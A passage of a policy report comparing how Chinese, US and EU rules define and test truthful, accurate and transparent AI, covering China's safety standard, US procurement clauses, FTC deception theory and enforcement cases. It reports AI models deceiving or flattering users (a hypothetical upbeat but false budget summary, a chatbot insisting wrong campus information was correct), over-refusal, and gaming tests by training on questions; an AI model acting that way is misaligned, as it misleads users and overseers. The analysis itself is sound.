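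A provider must therefore prevent harmful falsehoods but only has to try to avoid ordinary mistakes. The Measures don't define "harmful", which leaves the authorities to decide which falsehoods fall under the stricter duty.

### Factual, authentic or politically acceptable?

The word 真实 can mean "true", "real" or "authentic", and translators of these rules have used more than one sense. AGORA uses "veracity" for the quality that training data should have, whereas Cai and Zhu use "authenticity".

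When applied to output, "truthful" most naturally means factually accurate. Sun and Zeng interpret the draft's accuracy provisions as targeting hallucination, a model's tendency to produce inaccurate or baseless statements. They connect this with the CAC's wider concern that people could use the technology to spread misinformation and manipulate public opinion.

For training data, "authentic" is a better translation of 真实性. The clause lists accuracy separately, so 真实性 presumably adds a further requirement. The draft also used 真实 for the "real identity information" that users had to provide. An invented medical record, for example, could be medically accurate without describing a real patient. On this reading, the companies had reason to worry about data generated by other models, which might never count as authentic even if it contained no mistakes.

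CSET reads the standards that implement these rules more politically. Its introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft national standard, describes the main aim as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET says a related draft on training data, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, covers both preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Party rule.

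These describe whole standards and don't define 真实. The word doesn't have to carry a political meaning in the Measures, because a separate clause covers political acceptability and takes priority over truth. A chatbot that accurately described a famine or a corruption case could still "harm the national image", and the Measures contain no defence for true statements. The final text also removed 真实 from the rule on output and kept it only in the rule on training data.

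### How the standard took shape

TC260, the committee for cybersecurity standards, had to turn these duties into requirements companies could test. The first attempt, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), came out in October and returned to a duty of result. Output had to agree with scientific common sense and "mainstream perception", and it must not contain "erroneous content". The draft was stricter than the Measures it was supposed to support, which had dropped such a duty three months earlier.

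SAC/TC260 relented in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document that companies then used for their filings. From February 2024, providers had to take "technical measures" to bring output closer to scientific knowledge and mainstream perception and to "reduce the erroneous content therein". Every later version has kept this wording.

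The pass marks for prohibited content hardly changed over the same period, but their status did. They were requirements in the 2023 draft and the February 2024 document, but the draft national standard of May 2024 moved them into an appendix "for reference". The final standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, put the most important one back in the main text, requiring at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of the listed risks. The detailed test methods are still for reference.

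The final standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the public security ministry helped to draft it. Although it is only a recommended standard, its introduction describes it as supporting the filing process.

### Thirty-one risks and 2,000 questions

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, with a minimum number for each risk, and updates it at least once a month.

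| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values, including false and harmful information | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, including inaccuracy | 2 | 20 | 40 |
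| **Total** | **31** | | **1,130** |

The provider can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. Inaccuracy is a listed risk only for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. Even for those services, it counts only if the content is "grossly inconsistent" with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception. If a general chatbot gives the wrong train time, the mistake doesn't fall under any of the 31 risks unless someone considers it harmful.

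Evaluators then draw questions at random and check the answers. They assess the model's raw output, before any filter that the service may apply.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
| Output, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 |
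| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items per type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Accuracy of output | None | Documents describe technical measures to improve it | No limit |

A model can therefore pass with 100 faulty answers out of 1,000. This is odd given Article 4's absolute ban, since many of those answers would contain prohibited content. The likely explanation is that the standard relies on filters to catch much of this content before users see it. The questions also target known risks, so a model that fails 10% of them should fail less often in everyday use.

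The figures are more worrying for falsehoods. If a company writes only the minimum number of questions, 50 of its 2,000 deal with false and harmful information and 20 with inaccuracy. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 35 of these 70 questions, and a model that failed only those would score 96.5%. Even if the sample happened to include all 70, failing them all would still give a score of 93%, which is a pass. Evaluators can also mark down harmful falsehoods in answers to other questions, but without a separate pass mark for falsehoods, the standard does not make companies fix them.

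The provider also strongly influences how hard the test is, because it writes the questions. The 2024 document allowed companies to assess themselves if at least three responsible officers, including the legal representative, signed the report. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat the signature rule. For its pilot trials, the committee relied on companies' self-assessment with guidance from a technical support group, according to SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*.

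### What the refusal tests add

One bank has at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, such as requests for content that incites separatism. The other has questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and about gender, age and health. Without this second bank, a company could pass the safety test with a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive.

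The second test still reveals little about whether a model's answers are true, because it counts refusals without grading the answers. A model that answered 300 questions on Chinese history with invented dates would pass. Evaluators might notice the invented dates in the output test, but only if they considered them harmful or the model served a sensitive purpose.

### Truth in the training data

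The standard requires truth most directly in its rules on annotation, the work of labelling examples from which a model learns. For examples that teach a model to perform tasks, the company's rules must guide annotators towards data that is true, accurate, objective and diverse. Staff check a sample of each batch by hand. If they find inaccurate content, the annotators must redo the batch. If they find illegal or unhealthy content, the company must discard the batch.

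For the much larger mass of data it collects from the internet, a company must instead exclude any source in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy information". That term mainly covers the first 29 risks and leaves out two, including inaccuracy. A website full of harmless but false trivia could therefore remain in the training data, although Article 7 of the Measures requires the company to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy.

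### What a provider has to do

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China must take measures to improve the chatbot's accuracy and be able to describe them. If the service can influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm. The standard gives the question banks, samples and pass marks for this. When the company finds illegal content, it must remove it and correct the model. A company that uses generative AI only internally has none of these duties under the Measures.

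In the assessment, evaluators check accuracy by reading the company's policies and technical plans. A company might describe how its model looks up answers in an encyclopedia, and the evaluator would confirm that the plan includes this measure. The recommended method doesn't include asking the model any factual questions to test whether the lookup works. By the definition used here, this hollows out "accurate", because a company can meet the requirement with a model that is often wrong. The ban on harmful falsehoods is closer to a testable requirement, although the lack of a pass mark weakens it.

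### Accuracy, truthfulness or honesty?

None of the tests in the standard is an accuracy test, which would ask the model neutral questions and count the correct answers. The output test comes closer to measuring truthfulness, but it covers only falsehoods that are harmful or that occur in a sensitive service, and it combines them with 29 other risks, most of which are unrelated to truth.

Even for sensitive services, the benchmark is accepted knowledge and opinion, which can differ from the truth. The Chinese text of the standard treats content as inaccurate if it seriously departs from 科学常识或主流认知, "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", so a scientifically correct answer can fail because it contradicts what most people believe. In the early 1980s, for example, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A medical chatbot that correctly named a bacterium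 as the cause would have failed both criteria. Every accuracy test needs reference answers, and researchers' tests also rely on what experts currently accept, but they don't usually mark an answer wrong because it is unpopular.

The standard has no step for testing honesty. If a chatbot recommends a useless herbal cure for diabetes, the answer fails the output test whether the model is mistaken or is contradicting what it "believes" in the sense of the MASK benchmark. A model that always repeated the mainstream view under pressure would do well even if it held a different belief.

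The February 2024 document came closest to addressing model honesty when it told providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans. The draft national standard published three months later omitted that sentence, and it did not return in 2025. Honesty (诚信) is one of the twelve core socialist values, but the eight risks listed under those values do not include a model saying something it does not believe.

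## Truthful in US and EU law: truth-seeking, deception and accuracy

The requirement that AI be truthful became weaker in US government contracts, much as it did in China's rules for generative AI. In July 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models developed to be truthful. By October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, required vendors to make only "reasonable efforts". Companies that sell to the public are instead subject to consumer protection law, which requires their claims about their products to be true. EU law requires high-risk AI systems and personal data to be accurate. Neither EU law nor US federal law imposes a general duty to build truthful models.

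### From accurate use to truthful models

Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020) requires agencies to ensure that their use of AI is "accurate, reliable, and effective" and fits the purpose for which the developer trained the system. This ties accuracy to a task, so a model that sorts benefit claims well could comply even if it answered questions about history incorrectly. Agencies must also test their AI regularly and fix or retire systems that fall short.

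Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), covers only large language models and concerns the models themselves. Its truth-seeking principle requires them to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

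Acknowledging uncertainty is probably the easiest of these to test. An agency could ask a model 200 questions on which experts disagree and count how often it presents one answer as settled. But the order contains no test or maximum error rate, and it required the budget office to allow for technical limitations.

The order requires both truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the requirement to make such judgments visible by disclosing, for example, the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. The order does not let vendors meet the truth-seeking requirement this way, so a vendor cannot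 excuse false answers by publishing the instructions that caused them.

### The documents a vendor supplies

The budget office's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. This is memorandum M-26-04. It repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". An agency buying a language model must request at least:

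- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

A vendor could supply all of this without testing whether its model is truthful, because the memorandum does not specify which tests a card must cover.

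Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it. They can request the system prompts that govern answers to contested questions, the results of bias tests, and scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy". They can also ask about changes a vendor made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. A company that adjusted its model for the EU AI Act or a Colorado statute might therefore have to disclose those adjustments.

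Agencies should make the relevant disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. That wording applies to the disclosure documents, not to the truth of the model's output. It also matters under the False Claims Act, a federal statute, because a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to payment can owe three times the government's loss. A vendor therefore takes a much bigger risk by lying about its model than by selling one that produces false output.

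The requirements have applied to new solicitations since 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report bad outputs. Where practicable, they should also amend existing contracts, and do so before extending them. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, and a clause in a signed contract would not lapse merely because the memorandum expired.

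### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a complete clause. The department issued the letter on 8 May, about two months after the deadline. It applies where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying, but not yet to the management and operating contracts under which contractors run most of the national laboratories.

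The clause defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". A model can be oriented towards accuracy and still often be wrong. The order required the model to acknowledge uncertainty in its answers, but the clause instead requires the vendor to document the model's known weaknesses and warn users about them. Under the clause, an engineer who asks a chatbot about an untested alloy may get a confident answer and find the warning only in the manual.

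The vendor guarantees that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual output, such as using curated data, suitable benchmarks and safeguards against invented content. One wrong answer is not a breach, but if the department reports repeated or systemic errors, the vendor must take reasonable corrective measures at its own expense, within a period both sides agree on.

Enforcement then goes through several steps:

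1. The department gives written notice of a material failure to comply.
2. The vendor submits a plan to correct it and carries out the plan within a set period.
3. If the vendor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend functions of the system and record the failure for future bids.
4. It can also end the contract under the contract's other terms.

The order directed agencies to charge the vendor the cost of taking the system out of service, but the clause does not mention this cost.

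By the definition used here, the guarantee about processes hollows out "truthful", because a vendor can meet it with a model that is often wrong. But elsewhere in the letter, the department tells contracting officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations. If an officer requires 95% accuracy on an agreed set of questions, the department can test whether the vendor has met that requirement. The duty will therefore be more exact in some contracts than in others.

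### "Reasonable efforts" at the GSA

The GSA wrote two drafts before it settled on a clause for agencies to use. Under the March 2026 draft, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) reports. That draft also gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. The June draft pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and contained an "Unbiased AI Principles" framework, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) list among its key obligations.

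Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft framework (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October. The term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone from it, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

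| Text | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Order 13960, December 2020 | Agencies | Their use of AI is "accurate, reliable, and effective" |
| Order 14319, July 2025 | Agencies, when buying | Models "shall be truthful" |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Agencies, when buying | Contracts address the principles; vendors supply documents |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Vendor | "Reasonably designed processes" to promote factual output |
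| GSA clause, October 2026 | Vendor | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |

The GSA's wording also includes a separate "must" for acknowledging uncertainty, so reasonable efforts may not be a defence to a breach of that duty. Oddly, the sentence as drafted puts the duty on the contractor rather than the model.

The government can test a model automatically for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and it can suspend the model at any time. A vendor must report within seven days any material change that makes the output materially less truthful. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor's share of the decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order's value.

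The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November.

### When a company's claims are deceptive

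Unlike these clauses, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act protects ordinary customers. It prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to show that anyone was actually misled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains.

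The law therefore looks at what the company led people to believe. What the model says matters only as evidence of whether the company's claims were true. Four versions of a personal finance chatbot show the difference:

| What happens | Are the chatbot's statements true? | Deception by the company? |
|---|---|---|
| It misstates an interest rate, and the company has clearly warned that it makes mistakes | No | Probably not |
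| The company advertises 95% accuracy, but its own tests found 80% | Mostly | Yes |
| The company calls it impartial but has trained it to recommend a sister company's loans, which it describes correctly | Yes | Probably |
| The same training, with a clear and repeated notice to users | Yes | Probably not |

In the third row, every sentence the customer reads could be true, and the product would then pass an accuracy test. The law still applies because the company hid the product's aim. But if a company promises little about accuracy, the FTC has little to enforce.

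### The dispute over "truthful outputs"

The administration has tried to use this law against state AI rules. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to Tech Policy Press. The FTC took more than six months. On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, it announced a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and it took comments until the end of that month (FTC press release, 2026). A policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP (2026) points out.

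Its central argument is that AI companies have promised accurate and objective answers, expressly or by implication. A company that secretly steers its model towards other goals, including ideological ones, may therefore be deceiving customers. Earlier FTC work on AI mostly dealt with exaggerated claims about what products could do, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

The December order singled out Colorado's AI Act, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes. The FTC's proposal also names the act, although Colorado had already revised it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC believes that a company might suppress a correct result because it fears liability for unequal outcomes between groups, and that obeying state law would not be a defence against a charge of deception.

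"Truthful" is an awkward word for many of the systems such a law covers, because they make predictions. The statement that an applicant has a chemistry degree is true or false, but an employer can check the accuracy of a suitability score of 71 out of 100 only across many applicants. If a hiring tool learned from managers who had undervalued women, adjusting its scores might make them more accurate.

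The claim that the FTC Act overrides state law is also weak because a company that can adjust its model for Colorado, and tell its users so, can obey both laws. The FTC itself says that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims, in a text reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith (2026) adds that the company would have to disclose those aims repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, argues that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. After examining what the main AI providers promise their users, it also doubts that the FTC would have a viable basis for enforcement.

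Some critics accept part of the theory. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, considers hidden objectives a real consumer problem because people rely on AI for important decisions and deserve to know what a system is designed to pursue. This part of the theory does not depend on anyone's politics, as the loan example shows.

### Does "truth-seeking" impose a political test?

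The government argues that developers had already built politics into their models and that the 2025 order removes it. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, and a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. The Viking pictures are the better example because they were historically wrong, whatever one thinks of the motive. The order also applies only to what the government buys, and it acknowledges that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

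However, the order names one ideology to avoid and none from the other side. It counts the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, though researchers study both and disagree about them. A vendor might reasonably worry about a model that accurately summarised a published study of unconscious bias. Trump's remarks at the signing added to this concern. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that he attacked "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, makes a related objection to the FTC proposal. It argues that the agency would decide which outputs are accurate enough, and that this would discriminate by viewpoint and violate the First Amendment.

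On its own, the truth-seeking principle is not partisan, because it applies equally to a model that favors the left and one that favors the right. The political risk comes from the principle paired with it and from who judges whether a model complies.

The two principles can also conflict. Under the Energy Department's clause, a model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage" any viewpoint. But accurate answers disadvantage some viewpoints, such as the view that humans are not responsible for global warming or that approved genetically modified food is poisonous. The clause does not settle which principle prevails. A vendor that has its model present both sides as equally supported makes the model more neutral but less truthful.

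The GSA reduced this problem by dropping most of the language on ideology, but it kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", and officials decide what that means. Publishing the test questions in advance would make political misuse easier to spot, although developers could then train their models on the questions.

### Accuracy without truthfulness in the EU

EU legislators avoided the argument over ideology by regulating accuracy in particular settings. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Like the other rules for high-risk systems, these will not apply before December 2027.

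The article sets no minimum accuracy, and the choice of metric can make a poor system look good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job. A tool that rejects everyone is right about 950 of them, so its provider could declare 95% accuracy even though it never finds a suitable candidate. The European Parliament wanted the declaration to be free of misleading statements, but the final article omits that sentence. Article 13 still requires the instructions as a whole to be correct and complete, and a provider that declared only the 95% figure would have trouble arguing that its instructions met that requirement. The standard on accuracy could specify which metrics to use.

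A declared figure makes "accurate" more exact, because an inspector can repeat the measurement. But only high-risk systems must declare one, and most general chatbots are not high-risk.

The General Data Protection Regulation covers many more systems, but its accuracy rule applies only to personal data. Such data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and a company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A teacher can demand a correction if a chatbot falsely says she has a criminal conviction, but nobody can if it gives the wrong year for the Battle of Waterloo, because the regulation protects identifiable living people. EU consumer law also prohibits misleading commercial practices and, like US consumer law, applies to what the company claims.

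### What a vendor could offer as evidence

A vendor that wants to show a US agency that its model is truth-seeking has several kinds of evidence to choose from:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factual benchmark | Share of neutral questions answered correctly | False statements made under pressure |
| Questions with no settled answer | Whether the model admits uncertainty | Whether it misstates facts that are settled |
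| Pairs of prompts from opposing political sides | Whether it treats both sides alike | Whether either answer is true |
| Citations in the output | Where a statement supposedly comes from | Whether the source supports it |
| Reports from users | Errors that staff noticed | Convincing errors |
| Honesty benchmark, such as MASK | How often the model contradicts its own belief under pressure | Misleading omissions |

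Only the honesty benchmark measures honesty, and neither M-26-04 nor the Energy Department's clause requires vendors to supply one. The memorandum mentions honesty once, in its optional tier, as one of four qualities joined by "or", so an agency could ask for accuracy scores instead and still comply. The Energy Department requires vendors to keep records of tests for bias, accuracy and neutrality, but not honesty. The GSA's right to test "truthfulness" might cover honesty, depending on the test.

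Suppose the Energy Department buys a chatbot that summarises reports on construction projects. The contract requires 95% accuracy, and the vendor shows that the chatbot answers 96% of 1,000 neutral questions correctly. A manager asks for an upbeat summary for a visiting senator, and the chatbot writes that a project is on budget. When a colleague asks it directly, it correctly answers that the project is $40 million over budget.

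An accuracy test made up of neutral questions misses this. The department could demand corrective measures if such summaries kept appearing, but only after someone noticed them. It could check for the problem before signing by requesting an honesty score, or by asking the chatbot for cheerful summaries of 50 projects known to be over budget.

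## What regulators and courts have enforced

Regulators and courts have decided most AI cases under laws that predate the AI rules described earlier. The Italian data protection authority has fined chatbot companies over their privacy notices, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against inflated accuracy claims, and a Chinese court has applied tort law to a chatbot's mistake. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but in early December the Commission was still assessing answers to its questions.

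### Eleven cases

GDPR stands for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

| Date | Case | Authority | Legal basis | Word at issue | Remedy | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Pieces Technologies | Texas attorney general | Texas consumer law | Truthful (accuracy claims) | Disclosure of how it measures accuracy | Settled |
| November 2024 | OpenAI | Italian data protection authority | GDPR | Transparent | €15 million fine and a publicity campaign | Court annulled it in March 2026 |
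| December 2024 | Rytr | FTC | FTC Act | Truthful (false reviews) | Ban on a review-writing service | FTC set it aside in December 2025 |
| January 2025 | DoNotPay | FTC | FTC Act | Truthful (claims about quality) | $193,000 and limits on advertising | Final order |
| February 2025 | Dun & Bradstreet Austria | EU Court of Justice | GDPR | Transparent | A right to an explanation | Final ruling on the law |
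| March 2025 | Complaint by Arve Hjalmar Holmen against OpenAI | Norwegian, now Irish, data protection authority | GDPR | Truthful (accurate personal data) | None yet | Pending |
| April 2025 | Replika | Italian data protection authority | GDPR | Transparent | €5 million fine | Company has challenged it in court |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | Campaigns against AI misuse and missing labels | Cyberspace Administration of China | AI and online content rules | Transparent | Removal of products, posts and accounts | Official totals published |
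| August 2025 | Workado | FTC | FTC Act | Truthful (accuracy claims) | Evidence for future claims | Final order |
| January 2026 | User's claim against a chatbot provider | Hangzhou Internet Court | Civil Code and generative AI rules | Truthful | None; claim dismissed | Final |
| August to October 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | EU AI Office | AI Act | Controllable | Requests for information | Commission is assessing the replies |

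Eight of the eleven rest entirely on data protection or consumer law. The Hangzhou court applied tort law, but used China's generative AI rules to decide how careful the company had to be. Only the AI Office's requests and the Chinese campaigns rest mainly on newer rules, and neither has led to a published ruling on what those rules require.

None of the eleven cases depended on the term "human-centric". "Controllable" is at issue only in the AI Office's inquiry, which is still undecided. The other cases concern transparency or some form of accuracy, for which older laws already had usable rules.

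Few of the cases establish much about how an AI system behaved. The four American cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations. Only the EU's Court of Justice and the Hangzhou court ruled on the substance of a dispute, and the EU court was interpreting a law rather than judging a system.

### Dun & Bradstreet: the explanation has to be the real one

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). The customer wanted to know why, and the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

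In 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused to do so, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court, where an expert advised the judges that the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

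The CJEU answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in clear and plain language, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

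A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally prevail.

The word "actually" makes this more demanding than the AI Act's right to the "main elements" of a decision. Under the AI Act, the bank in the earlier loan example could blame the applicant's debts without mentioning her postcode. The CJEU's ruling requires that she be able to understand which of her data went into the decision, so the bank would have to disclose that it used her postcode.

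The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank does not necessarily avoid the rule by having a loan officer confirm the refusal.

By the definition used here, the ruling sharpens "transparent" for explanations, but it does not require interpretability. It came more than five years after the customer won her case in Austria, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

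### Italy's fines on OpenAI and Replika

The Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, was the first regulator in Europe to act against ChatGPT. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its decision to fine OpenAI, traces the case to press reports about a bug on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data.

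Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. The authority said OpenAI had failed to report a data breach, trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, published an inadequate privacy policy, neglected to check users' ages and not run an earlier information campaign. Transparency here meant telling people what the company did with their data, and had little to do with how ChatGPT arrives at an answer.

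On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge needed only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which was that the Garante was no longer the right authority.

Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of that base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. Italy's Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, and the Garante fined OpenAI almost nine months later.

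The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that OpenAI had completed before February 2024, and that only continuing ones passed to Ireland. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, pending proceedings move to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The judge added that if competence depended on the type of infringement, a court would have to examine the merits before knowing whether the authority could act.

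The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga are less confident. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports, they point out that the judge never held that Ireland could punish what OpenAI did before it had an Irish base, and if Ireland can't, nobody can. They also warn that other foreign companies could do the same, launching first and then setting up in a country of their choice before any case ends. When they wrote in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

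The temporary ban achieved more than the fine. Within weeks, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The paper also notes that the Garante has removed the annulled decision from its website, which makes the case harder to study.

The Garante fined another chatbot company, Luka, €5 million in April 2025 for conduct in the same period as OpenAI's, although PPC Land calls the OpenAI penalty the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch. Luka, an American company, operates Replika, a companion app whose users create a virtual friend to act as a confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The Garante found that in February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did nothing to verify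 users' ages, despite claiming to exclude minors. The age checks it introduced later were still deficient. The European Data Protection Board lists the GDPR's transparency articles among those Luka infringed.

Luka has challenged the fine in court, according to a note on the order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The Garante has opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model.

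Few products raise the question of whether AI serves people as clearly as an artificial romantic partner that also poses as a therapist. The Garante still decided the case on privacy notices, legal grounds and age checks, because the GDPR has rules on those and none on whether a chatbot is good for its users.

### Who answers for a false statement?

ChatGPT produced a story in which Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. On 20 March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy rule for personal data. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. The Irish authority had taken over the complaint by June 2025, and it was still pending 20 months after filing, according to noyb's case page.

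The case is difficult because a company can stop a chatbot from repeating a falsehood without correcting the model. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. ChatGPT has also stopped telling the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's new access to web search. If the Irish authority accepts this as a correction, "accurate" will describe what users see. If it requires OpenAI to change the model, someone will need a way to check whether the false association is gone.

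Courts have dealt with false output faster, and they disagree about who is responsible for it. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court treated a false claim by xAI's chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group, as xAI's responsibility, and issued an interim injunction barring xAI from letting Grok repeat it. Four months earlier, a court in the US state of Georgia had rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as an accused embezzler. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and to the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim.

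The Hangzhou Internet Court described a provider's duties to its users in more detail, in a case brought by a man surnamed Liang. In June 2025, Liang asked a chatbot about a university campus and received wrong information. When he objected, the chatbot still said the information was correct, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

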